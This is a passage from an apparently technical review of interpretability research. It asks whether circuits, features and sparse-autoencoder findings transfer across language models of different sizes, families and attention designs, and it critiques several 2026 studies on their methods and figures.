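The circuits also differ in their components. Pythia-160M's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits, so this model, the smallest that solves the task, presumably relies on induction heads to detect the repeated name. In all of the models, copy suppression heads perform part of the last step by lowering the probability of words that have already appeared. These heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small because they suppress the correct name, but they help in Pythia because they suppress the wrong one. A researcher generalizing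 from GPT-2 small would therefore be right to expect these heads in Pythia but could be wrong about their effect.

Circuits also grew with model size. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.72 for both the IOI and subject-verb agreement tasks, 0.9 for the years task and 0.6 for the pronoun task. All four correlations are positive, but each rests on only a handful of models, so the lower ones could easily be due to chance. Tigges and colleagues attribute the growth to more heads performing the same role, with no sign that heads in larger models specialise further.

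The paper cautions that this result may not generalize, because all the models came from one family with one training recipe and the tasks had to be easy enough for small models. Harder tasks that can be solved in more ways might show a different pattern.

### Whether a small model can stand in for a large one

If the same algorithm recurs, a researcher might be able to study the small model and skip the large one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for when this is safe that does not require anyone to describe the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm alone. They then check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models share an algorithm, the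 result should be a coin toss. With $n$ rounds of two comparisons each, and $s$ the number of times that a model's own variant is closer, the score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If coin tosses decided which variant each model is closer to, $s$ would be about $n$ and the score about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0.

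Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on the IOI task. The average score was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, in which GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium shared one circuit and the Pythia models shared another. Sun and Toneva conclude that interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to understand how Pythia-2.8B does the task.

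A researcher who studied only Pythia-160M would miss a component of the larger circuit, because that model has no duplicate-token heads. Another possible confound is that models of one family share their training data and architecture, which could make their representations similar for reasons unrelated to names. Sun and Toneva tested the method on small transformers that they had programmed with six known algorithms. It separated algorithms that sort their input from algorithms that count, with an average score of 0.01 between the two groups. But those transformers never learned from text, so the test does not rule out the confound for GPT-2 and Pythia.

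A stricter test is to predict the larger model's circuit before anyone has looked for it. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, give every attention head and MLP of a small model a score for its importance to a task. They then learn a matrix $W$ that converts these scores, $s_S$, into predicted scores for the components of a larger model:

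$$\hat{s}_L = s_S W, \qquad m = \sigma(\hat{s}_L)$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes each predicted score into a number between 0 and 1, which says how far to preserve that component. While the larger model reads a corrupted prompt, the researchers set the activation of each component $j$ to a mixture:

$$\tilde{A}_j = m_j A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_j)A_j^{\text{corrupt}}$$

Training adjusts $W$ so that the larger model gives nearly the same output as on the clean prompt, and penalises preserving too many components. The hardest version of the test trains $W$ on five tasks and applies it to a sixth. The score is how much of the model's behaviour the predicted circuit preserves, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. A random matrix scores 0.25.

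The method transferred circuits best from the one-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to the three-billion-parameter one. Across six tasks, the circuits it predicted for an unseen task scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.38 for circuits the researchers found directly in the larger model. Shao and colleagues report that transfer weakens over wider gaps in model size and is much poorer in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. On multiple-choice questions, the best predicted circuit for the three-billion-parameter Llama model reached 103% of the directly found circuit's score. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the best prediction reached 50% from the smallest model and 45% from the middle one. Within Qwen2.5, it reached about 30%.

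The percentages can mislead because they also depend on the score of the circuit used for comparison. The Llama predictions scored 0.48, 0.51 and 0.46, so they hardly changed with the size gap, but the comparison circuit scored 0.47 in the three-billion-parameter model and 1.02 in the eight-billion one. The 103% is therefore due in large part to a weak direct result. In Qwen2.5, going from 1.5 to three billion parameters gave no better recovery than going from 0.5 to three billion, which suggests that the model family matters at least as much as the size gap.

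Still, the small model does contribute information. When Shao and colleagues shuffled its importance scores, performance fell back to near 0.25 on four of the six tasks. They also replaced the learned matrix with a rule that matches layers by relative depth, and this did no better than the random matrix on any task. A component's relative depth in one model is apparently not enough to find its counterpart in another, even when both models belong to the same family.

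### One task, several circuits

All these comparisons assume that a model has one circuit for a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show why this assumption is risky. They ran an ordinary circuit search on an equal mix of two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a model reads, for example, that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and has to say what box D contains.

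In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition failed on entity binding, with a faithfulness of −0.17 on a scale where 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. The circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, matching or beating the separate circuits. Almost all of its connections came from one or both of those circuits, so high faithfulness does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

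A circuit found on one variant of a task may not work on another. Rai and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using variants of four tasks, such as indirect object identification (IOI) sentences with three people instead of two. Across 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in only one direction in 86, and in neither direction in seven.

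Results varied widely by task. In sequence completion, a task researchers use to study induction heads, all nine pairs of variants transferred both ways. Only three of 21 IOI pairs did, and none of the seven in GPT-2 small, where researchers first described the IOI circuit. Some failures may be slight, since the test counts any drop larger than sampling noise. Others were large, such as in Qwen2.5-7B, where the score of the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth.

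Their remedy is to group the examples before searching for circuits, using estimates of which connections matter for each example. This separated different tasks and did fairly well on the seven pairs where nothing transferred, but on subtler differences it did not consistently beat random splits.

This changes what comparisons across model sizes can establish, although it is not such a comparison itself. Tigges and colleagues used 70 sentences from one generator for the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Even if a larger and a smaller model handle that kind of sentence the same way, they may differ on sentences with three people. Larger circuits might also contain more mechanisms as well as more heads doing the same job, and we can't distinguish these by counting components.

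### Models of the same size with different circuits

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) holds size constant by comparing three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only eight of 64 sub-networks. Xu grouped attention heads by where they attend, ablated each group, and measured the change in how often the model's top prediction was right. Random heads from the same layers were ablated as a control. The changes on the IOI task, in percentage points, were as follows.

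| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group of attention heads mattered most in each model. Previous-token heads were essential in Pythia, while removing them from OLMoE improved its accuracy. Removing them from Pythia had no effect on its accuracy at completing years, so general damage does not explain the Pythia result. Xu also tested continuing sequences such as the days of the week and recalling which person lives in which city. He concludes that researchers can reuse the procedure but have to work out the circuit again for each new model.

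The result for name movers seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers and copy suppression heads account for most of the last step in Pythia, but the two studies measured different things. Xu chose heads by attention alone and measured the final answer after ablation, when other heads may have compensated for the ones removed. Tigges and colleagues also required the heads to pass a test of their function, and measured their direct contribution to the answer. Backup heads may take over in Pythia 1B as they do in GPT-2 small: when Xu removed name movers and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model scored the wrong name above the right one.

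The models also look more alike when measured by the margin between the two names. Removing S-inhibition heads from OLMoE left its accuracy unchanged but cut this margin from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore contribute in all three models, which is not apparent from the table alone.

Xu's main claim is that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model have the same most important group at a comparable strength. This is doubtful even on his own figures, since removing previous-token heads was the most damaging ablation in both OLMo and OLMoE on the task about people and cities, with losses of 32 and 38 points. There is also reason for caution about his set-up, because he reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of IOI sentences, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on nearly the same template. However, the three larger models scored above 99% on the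 same comparison.

Finally, there is only one trained copy of each model, so differences that look like effects of architecture or data could come from the random seed. In Trott's experiment, even simple previous-token heads appear in different layers depending on the seed. Xu acknowledges that he cannot separate the effects of the seed from those of architecture or data.

### Architecture against scale

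Larger circuits should be harder to take apart, and many researchers expect interpretability to get harder as models grow. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the type of attention matters more than size. In ordinary attention, each head has its own queries and keys, which together determine where it attends, and its own values, which are the information it moves. In grouped-query attention, each head has its own queries, but several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Pythia uses ordinary attention, and Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention.

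Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, most important first, until performance had fallen by 80%. The tasks were IOI, repeated random tokens (which call for induction heads), and recalling facts such as the capital of France, using either facts the particular model knew or facts every model in its family knew. Each entry is the number of heads he had to remove.

| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts the family knew |
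|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

This evidence suggests that a few attention heads perform each task in Qwen2.5 regardless of model size, while Pythia often uses dozens. Venkatesh infers that large models with grouped-query attention may be much easier to analyse than people assume. He says these include most of the leading deployed models.

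The ablation counts for Qwen2.5 and Pythia may not use the same unit. As Venkatesh explains, ablating one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it, and in the Qwen2.5 models six or seven heads share each set. If one ablation in the table removes a whole set, the single ablation reported for IOI could affect six or seven heads, which is more than Pythia needed. On the induction task, the counts would rise to as many as 14, 36 and 42 heads for the three Qwen2.5 models, compared with 22 and 28 for the two larger Pythia models. The apparent advantage would then disappear for all but the smallest Qwen2.5 model. A large gap would remain only for factual recall, and even there Pythia-6.9B needed just four ablations on the facts it knew.

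The gap in factual recall could also arise because ablating the critical head damages the model in general. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, that head is in layer 0, the first layer, for both facts and the IOI task. Everything the model does later builds on that layer, so breaking it may ruin performance on any task. Venkatesh ablated random heads in middle layers as a control and saw no damage, but this does not test the effect of ablating a head in layer 0. In Xu's controls on OLMo, removing five random heads from layer 0 lowered accuracy at continuing sequences by 57 points on average. A better control would be to ablate the same layer-0 head and measure the effect on unrelated text. Venkatesh takes the dominance of the same head on easy and hard facts as a sign of a stable circuit, but a head that every task depends on would produce the same result. This objection does not apply to the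 smallest Qwen2.5 model, whose most important IOI head is in its last layer.

Comparing these two families also cannot isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, because Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in their training data, tokenizer and training recipe too, and Venkatesh gave them the factual questions in different formats. He acknowledges the training differences and says that settling the matter would take matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

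Some of his numbers are hard to reconcile. In the text, Qwen2.5-0.5B loses factual recall after eight ablations, but the table gives one. This discrepancy affects his claim that the circuit changes suddenly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, from more spread out to a single bottleneck. If one ablation is enough at every size, only the location of the critical head changes. In the text, he also attributes accuracy losses of 97.2% and 92.8% to a single shared set of keys and values in layer 0, but the table reports them for all the attention heads in that layer. He gives a range of four to 135 ablations for Pythia, but the IOI column includes values of two and three.

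The models may also have been doing the IOI task poorly. Venkatesh reports an average logit difference between the two names of 0.41 for Pythia-1.4B, or odds of about 1.5 to 1 for the right name. Xu measured 4.0 for the slightly smaller Pythia 1B, or about 55 to 1. Removing 80% of a small margin takes a much smaller change than removing 80% of a large one, so the IOI counts may be weak evidence of how either family handles the task when it does it well.

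Venkatesh concludes that Pythia-160M has no functional induction heads, because its predictions on repeated random tokens were worse than chance. Tigges and colleagues found induction heads active in the same model's IOI circuit. The two findings are compatible, because a head can perform the induction pattern even when the model fails the whole task, but a reviewer who had only one of them would form the wrong expectation.

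Difficulty does not simply rise with model size. Across successively larger Pythia models, the number of ablations needed fell from 135 to 36 to four for the facts each model answered correctly, but showed no steady trend for the facts they all answered correctly. The count also depends on what one ablation removes, so researchers cannot apply expectations from GPT-2 to a model with grouped-query attention without first converting the counts to the same units.

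### What carries over to a larger model

For the IOI task within the Pythia family, premise 1 holds up reasonably well. The models use much the same steps and kinds of attention head across a nearly twentyfold range of sizes. Between families, the kinds of head are often still recognisable, but their contributions differ and can even change sign. The steps and types of component are therefore the features most likely to recur in a new model, though it is safer to test for them than to assume they are present.

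Expectations about particular heads transfer badly. Heads change roles during the training of a single model, and Shao and colleagues found that relative depth did not help them locate the heads' counterparts in a larger model. The number of heads in a circuit tends to grow with the model, while how concentrated the circuit looks depends on the attention design, the variant of the task and how damage is measured. These problems affect premise 2 as much as premise 1, because a mechanism can persist while the ablation results researchers use to recognise it change.

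None of the comparisons between model sizes goes above eight billion parameters. Chinchilla is far larger, but it is a single model from 2022, and the circuit studied in it is only partly understood. Any claim that the IOI steps persist in today's leading models is an extrapolation from much smaller ones.

Within those limits, experience with small models can help a reviewer. Suppose an AI agent reports that a large model has no name movers, because ablating the ten heads that attend most to the right name left its accuracy unchanged. A reviewer who knows GPT-2 small will suspect that backup heads compensated, and one who knows the Pythia results will expect a larger model to have more of them. The reviewer would ask the agent to ablate the S-inhibition heads at the same time, and to report the margin between the two names as well as the accuracy.

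## Whether different models come to represent the same things

Representations are easier to compare than circuits. Comparing circuits requires a task that both models can do, and a researcher has to trace the components that perform it. To compare representations, a researcher gives two models the same inputs, records their activations, and measures how similar the activations are, without needing to know how either model uses them. Studies can therefore compare hundreds of pairs of models, including pairs that share no architecture or training data. Premise 1 is about features as well as circuits, and these studies are the main evidence on features.

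### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a vision model trained only on pictures and a language model trained only on text should come to organise their inputs in similar ways, because pictures and text both come from the same world. In their experiments, the more capable a language model was, the more closely its representations of captions resembled vision models' representations of the matching pictures.

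If the hypothesis is right, it helps the argument about reviewers considerably. Stronger models would resemble one another more than weaker ones do, and the features researchers know from today's models would be a fair sample of those they will find in later models.

Two models' activations cannot be compared number by number, because they differ in width (the number of dimensions) and the third dimension of one has no counterpart in the other. Researchers compare relations between inputs instead. One common measure is mutual nearest neighbours. For each input $i$, let $A_i$ be the $k$ other inputs whose activations are closest to it in the first model, and $B_i$ the $k$ closest in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common, across all $n$ inputs:

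$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i} |A_i \cap B_i|$$

With $k=10$, a beach picture and its caption contribute 0.4 if four of the ten captions closest to that caption belong to pictures among the ten closest to the beach picture.

The other common measure, linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), uses every pair of inputs. Let $X$ be the table of activations with one row per input, after subtracting each column's average. Then $K_X = XX^\top$ is an $n \times n$ table that gives the inner product of every two inputs' activations, which is large when they point the same way. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two models' tables:

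$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K_X, K_Y\rangle}{\lVert K_X\rVert\,\lVert K_Y\rVert}$$

where $\langle K_X, K_Y\rangle$ multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products, and $\lVert K\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that the tables are the same up to scale. CKA therefore asks for agreement on how similar any two inputs are, while mutual nearest neighbours asks only which inputs are closest.

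### How size can imitate convergence

CKA can be high for two models that have nothing to do with each other. As an illustration, fill two tables of activations with independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, with $n$ inputs and width $d$ in each, and leave out the centring. Each diagonal entry of $K_X$ compares an input with itself and is close to $d$. Each entry off the diagonal compares two unrelated inputs, so it averages zero, with a variance of $d$. In the numerator, the $n$ diagonal products contribute about $d^2$ each and the others cancel out, which leaves $nd^2$. In the denominator, $\lVert K_X\rVert^2$ is about $nd^2$ from the diagonal plus $n^2d$ from the rest, and the same holds for $K_Y$. So

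$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.09 at width 100 and 0.80 at width 4,000. In a wide space, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so each input resembles itself far more than any other input. Both tables have this pattern, which is enough to make them look alike. Centring barely changes the result. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions than their width allows, so the effect should be smaller for them than in this idealised case.

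Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this problem affects a whole class of similarity measures. Mutual nearest neighbours is largely unaffected, because two unrelated models score $k/(n-1)$ on average with $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, whatever their width. With ten neighbours and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.01.

Depth also tends to inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance similarities tends to be higher than the highest of 144. Since larger models are usually both wider and deeper, both effects make them look more alike, which is the same trend the Platonic hypothesis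 predicts.

### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how similar the same two models look when there is nothing to find. They shuffle the pairing, so that the picture of a beach goes with the caption for a bridge, and recompute the whole statistic, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they take a threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of such scores should exceed, and rescale the real score:

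$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25 after calibration, while a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.33. Calibration can therefore reverse which of two pairs of models scores higher.

They applied this to Huh and colleagues' own set-up, with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times as many. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours and show little sign of converging on the overall geometry, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45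 is not close to zero, so "little sign" may be slightly too strong, but most of the trend in CKA did come from size.

They also found no agreement across models in the distances between neighbouring inputs. For example, two models may both place a beach close to a harbour, but at different distances.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this interpretation. CKA uses the distances between all pairs of inputs, whereas mutual nearest neighbours uses only which inputs are close to each other. To separate the effect of including all inputs from the effect of using distances, the researchers needed a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but does not compare distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted how many of the $n-1$ links two models'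 trees share. On the same 204 pairs, this overlap also rose with capability after calibration, and it correlated at 0.97 with mutual nearest neighbours.

They then made both measures stricter by giving each shared link a weight that shrinks as the two models disagree about its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{t}\right)$$

Here $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models, and $t$ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at $t=1$, 39% at $t=0.1$ and almost nothing at $t=0.01$. At these three settings, the average score for neighbours fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the score for the tree fell almost in parallel. Some of this fall is automatic, because a stricter test can only lower the score. But the rise with capability also flattened for both measures, which is more informative. The researchers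 therefore think that models converge on which inputs go together, but mostly not on how far apart inputs are.

The spanning tree may be less global than it seems, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. A high correlation with mutual nearest neighbours is therefore partly due to how the tree is constructed. Either way, both studies found that stronger models increasingly share neighbours but share distances far less.

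These studies compare representations of captions with representations of pictures, using language models from 2023 or earlier. The trend with capability comes from those models, so extending it to much stronger ones is an extrapolation, as it was for circuits.

### Matching neurons and features one by one

Interpretability researchers usually want to know whether a model has a unit for something specific, such as French text or a name that has already occurred. This is more specific than knowing which inputs the model represents close together.

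In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that were identical except for their random seed and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons recurred across them. Superposition could explain this, because two networks could represent the same features but spread them over their neurons differently.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition, so Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared SAE features instead. One of their models was Pythia-160M. The other was a Mamba model of about the same size, which has no attention heads and instead carries a running state that it updates at each token. Both had learned from the same collection of text and used the same tokenizer. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 entries on every layer of each model, ran both models on a million tokens, and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. They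 then gave every Pythia feature $i$ the score of its best match anywhere in Mamba:

$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \text{corr}\left(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\ v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\right)$$

where $v$ is the list of a feature's activations across all the tokens.

A correlation like this is hard to judge on its own, so they repeated the procedure on models that should be more alike than Pythia and Mamba.

| Pythia's features matched with | What differs | Average best correlation |
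|---|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same model | SAE training | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained with another seed | SAE training and model seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | SAE training, model training and architecture | 0.74 |

Two sets of SAEs trained on the same model do not find quite the same features, and this accounts for most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect match. Changing the architecture lowers the similarity score by only 0.02 more than changing the seed does. When the researchers matched neurons rather than SAE features, they found almost no similarity between the two models.

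The features that matched best, with correlations near 1, typically responded to one token, such as a suffix, a digit or a punctuation mark. Features for more complex themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and the language model rater usually judged those below about 0.2 to make no sense. Two features with a moderate correlation may still be a real match, because they can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most strongly. Both models receive the identity of every token as input, so a matching pair of comma detectors is not much evidence that the models learned the same things. An untrained network would have been a useful fourth comparison, since it receives the tokens too.

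As with layers, selection raises the scores, because each is the best of several hundred thousand candidates. The two comparisons within Pythia go through the same selection, so the small gap between 0.76 and 0.74 is more reliable than either number. Mamba has twice as many layers, and therefore twice as many candidate features, so the difference due to architecture is probably a little larger than 0.02.

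Matching features in Pythia and Mamba tended to sit at the same relative depth, with layer 6 of Pythia's 12 corresponding to about layer 12 of Mamba's 24. In circuits, however, Shao and colleagues found that relative depth did not help locate a component's counterpart in a larger model.

Wang, Ge and colleagues also looked for Mamba's version of the induction circuit and found that models with similar features can use the same algorithm but carry it out at different token positions. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a transformer records at "sat" that "cat" came just before. Mamba also stores the pair and looks it up when "cat" returns, but its short-range mixing step combines "cat" and "sat" one token later, at "on", and writes them into the running state from there. When the researchers patched the input to the key layer at that position, the correct prediction weakened sharply,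 while patching it elsewhere made little difference. Someone relying on knowledge of induction heads would therefore expect the right algorithm in Mamba but look for it one token too early.

### One dictionary for several models

Matching dictionaries after training requires models with the same tokenizer. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that it also pairs only a minority of features, both in the work on Mamba and in a similar study by Michael Lan and colleagues. Ognev and colleagues instead train one dictionary for several models from the start.

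The study used four base models of one to two billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Because their tokenizers differ, it first cut each text into stretches that end at the same character in all four. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into strengths for 32,768 shared entries, and its own decoder, which turns those strengths back into activations. In half of the training steps, 128 entries are selected using all four models jointly. In the other half, they are selected using one model and applied to all four. The training objective also penalizes errors in reconstructing the other models' activations from one model's strengths.

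The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. When 128 entries were selected separately for each model on the same text, an average of 59 were common to all four. For a typical entry, 31.5 of the 50 positions that activated it most strongly were the same in all four models. The figure was 13.5 for separate SAEs that the researchers matched afterwards, and it would be close to zero by chance.

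*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) connects models through a common space of 3,072 dimensions. Each model has one linear map into the space and another out of it, and all the models share two small networks. Training moves the activations that different models produce for the same text closer together in this space. The researchers built the space from four models of 1.7 to four billion parameters, then trained one SAE on it, with 32 active features per input. For the same text, any two of the models shared about 24 of the 32 active features, a Jaccard overlap (features in both sets divided by features in either) of 0.59 to 0.61. Two random sets would have an overlap of about 0.001.

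OLMo-2-7B was added later and was not used to train the SAE. Its overlap with the other four models was 0.60 to 0.61, the same as the overlap among those four.

### Whether training finds the agreement or creates it

These numbers look like strong support for universality, but in both projects the training rewards agreement.

The OLMo result is the clearest case. To connect OLMo, Kim and colleagues trained a map from its activation for each text to the average of the positions that the other four models gave that text. The SAE therefore received nearly the same input whichever model processed the text, so it found nearly the same features. The result shows that the connection works on new text, but it is weak evidence that OLMo would have developed those features by itself.

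Before building the space, Kim and colleagues tested nine candidate models by fitting a linear map between each one's activations and those of a Llama model, then checking whether the map could pick out the matching text among 4,096. It succeeded at least 98% of the time for four candidates. They dropped the other five, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B, for which it succeeded less than 5% of the time. The overlap of 0.6 therefore describes models that had already proved easy to align, and Kim and colleagues say they restrict their claims to compatible models.

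That screening test is also some of the best evidence that different models represent texts in similar ways. It uses a simple linear map on texts the map has not seen, before anything has trained the models towards a common space, and models can fail it. Where the map succeeds, the two models must already arrange texts in closely related ways. The failures are harder to interpret. A smaller Gemma-3 model fits into the SharedSAE dictionary without trouble, so the whole family is unlikely to represent concepts unlike those in other models. The linear fit may have failed because of some property of the chosen layer or the scale of the activations.

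Ognev and colleagues tested how much the training objective contributes to the agreement between models. In an earlier configuration, they removed the term that makes one model's strengths reconstruct the others' activations. The correlation between models on a typical entry fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the overlap between their top 50 positions fell from 20 to 10, but reconstruction hardly changed. Apparently, many dictionaries describe the activations about equally well, and the extra term selects one whose entries agree across models. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that the shared entries are the units that any of the models computes with.

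Without that term the models still agreed considerably, but they were still choosing entries jointly, which favours agreement. When the researchers instead matched separately trained dictionaries afterwards, which removed that pressure, agreement was lower but still far above chance. This second figure probably understates how much the models share, because even SAEs trained separately on the same model disagree, while the jointly trained figure probably overstates it. The true extent of sharing is probably between 13.5 and 31.5 of the top 50 positions, at least for models of this size.

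A further check is to add a new model to a frozen dictionary. When Ognev and colleagues left out one of the four models and connected it afterwards, its reconstruction reached about 98% of what its own SAE achieved. A Qwen3.5 model that mostly uses a different form of attention reached 97%. But connecting a model requires training a new encoder and decoder, which together have over 130 million weights for a model of width 2,048 and learn, in part, to predict which entries the original models chose. Success shows that the new model's activations contain the same information in a form that a simple map can read, which is the lowest level in Shi and colleagues' ranking of claims. The good reconstruction also shows that these entries cover most of what varies in the activations, which a probe for one feature could not show.

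The evidence is weakest on how models use the features they share. Ognev and colleagues scored how well a written label predicts when a feature is active, and those scores correlated at about 0.9 across models. The scores for whether the feature affects the output as its label suggests correlated at 0.37 to 0.46. The researchers describe the functional agreement as partial. Steering with some features pushed all four models towards the same concept, but steering with features that only detect a particular token never did.

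Percentage scores can also make a shared tool look better than it is. Kim and colleagues report that their shared SAE keeps 94% to 99% of the usefulness of a separate one, on a scale where 0% means replacing the activations with zeros. Zeroing the activations does so much damage that almost anything scores well by comparison. The shared SAE still raised the models' prediction error two to six times as much as the separate SAEs did.

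They also passed activations through the common space to a tool that describes a Qwen2.5 model's activations in words. When the activations came from OLMo, a classifier that read the descriptions recognised eight of nine kinds of text at least 86% of the time, but it recognised the ninth, sentiment, only 6% of the time. A probe on the common space easily detected sentiment in OLMo, so the information was there but the tool failed to express it. Testing the tool on a few of the other kinds of text would not have revealed this failure.

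### What shared neighbours allow a researcher to expect

If a new model shares most of its neighbours with models that researchers already know, they can reasonably expect it to separate inputs along familiar lines, such as topic, language or tone. They can expect common, simple features to have counterparts, and can use labels from an older model as first guesses to test. They can also expect a linear probe for a familiar property to work once they have fitted it to the new model.

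Two networks can have matching representations and still use different algorithms, as networks that learned modular addition show. The Clock and the Pizza algorithms both place the numbers on a circle, so each number has the same neighbours in either network, but the outputs depend on the inputs in different ways. A measure that compares neighbours would show perfect agreement between the two encodings despite this difference.

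Kim and colleagues observed something similar in language models. They took one model's activation at the last token of a text, translated it into another model's space, and let the second model's upper layers finish the prediction. The result agreed with the second model's own prediction 72% to 88% of the time. It agreed with the first model's prediction only about as often as the two models' own predictions agreed with each other. When the text asked which AI model was answering, Qwen's upper layers produced the name Qwen from a Llama activation. The rest of the context still came from the receiving model, which must explain part of this. Even so, the upper layers could use a translated activation as they would have used one from their own model.

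*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) tries to separate what models represent from how they organise it, by comparing two code models of about seven billion parameters, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. For each of 58 constructs in the programming language Python, such as a `for` loop, Wilam wrote prompts that contain the construct and vary everything else, and kept the neurons that were active on all of them. He then excluded those that also fire when the keyword appears in a comment or a string. The constructs with many neurons of their own were largely the same in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for 57 constructs in Rust. But the signal was clearest in different layers, around 17 to 19 in Qwen and 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that universality holds for what models represent but not for how they organise the computation.

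The agreement in his study is more secure than the disagreement. He used the same cut-off in both models and at every layer, counting a neuron as active if its activation exceeded 0.5 in absolute value. But models can differ in the scale of their activations, and typical activation size varied by three orders of magnitude among Ognev and colleagues' four models. A fixed cut-off could therefore make the same organisation appear in early layers of one model and late layers of another. Nearly every neuron in Qwen's late layers passed the cut-off, which suggests that scale did affect the result. Setting a separate cut-off for each layer would show how much of the disagreement is real.

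Agreement between models also reveals little about what a larger model represents beyond what they share. Kim and colleagues connected Qwen3-14B to the space that they had built from much smaller models. It passed their tests of agreement, matching texts with the smaller models at least 99.9% of the time and falling in the right group on all nine kinds of text. Yet only 59% of the variance in its rescaled activations remained after they were mapped into the common space and back. Parameter count alone does not explain the loss, since Falcon3-10B kept 97%. Kim and colleagues attributed a similar loss in OLMo to its activations having more dimensions than the common space. Some of the lost variance may be noise that the rescaling had magnified. But if the larger model represents anything that the smaller ones do not, it could be in the missing 41%, and none of the measures of agreement would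 detect it.

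## How sparse-autoencoder findings change with model size and dictionary size

Premise 2 is that the tools report features and mechanisms in the same form at every model size. This is especially questionable for SAEs, because the choice of dictionary size affects what the dictionary contains. Differences between two published dictionaries may therefore come from the models, the dictionary sizes, or both.

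### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

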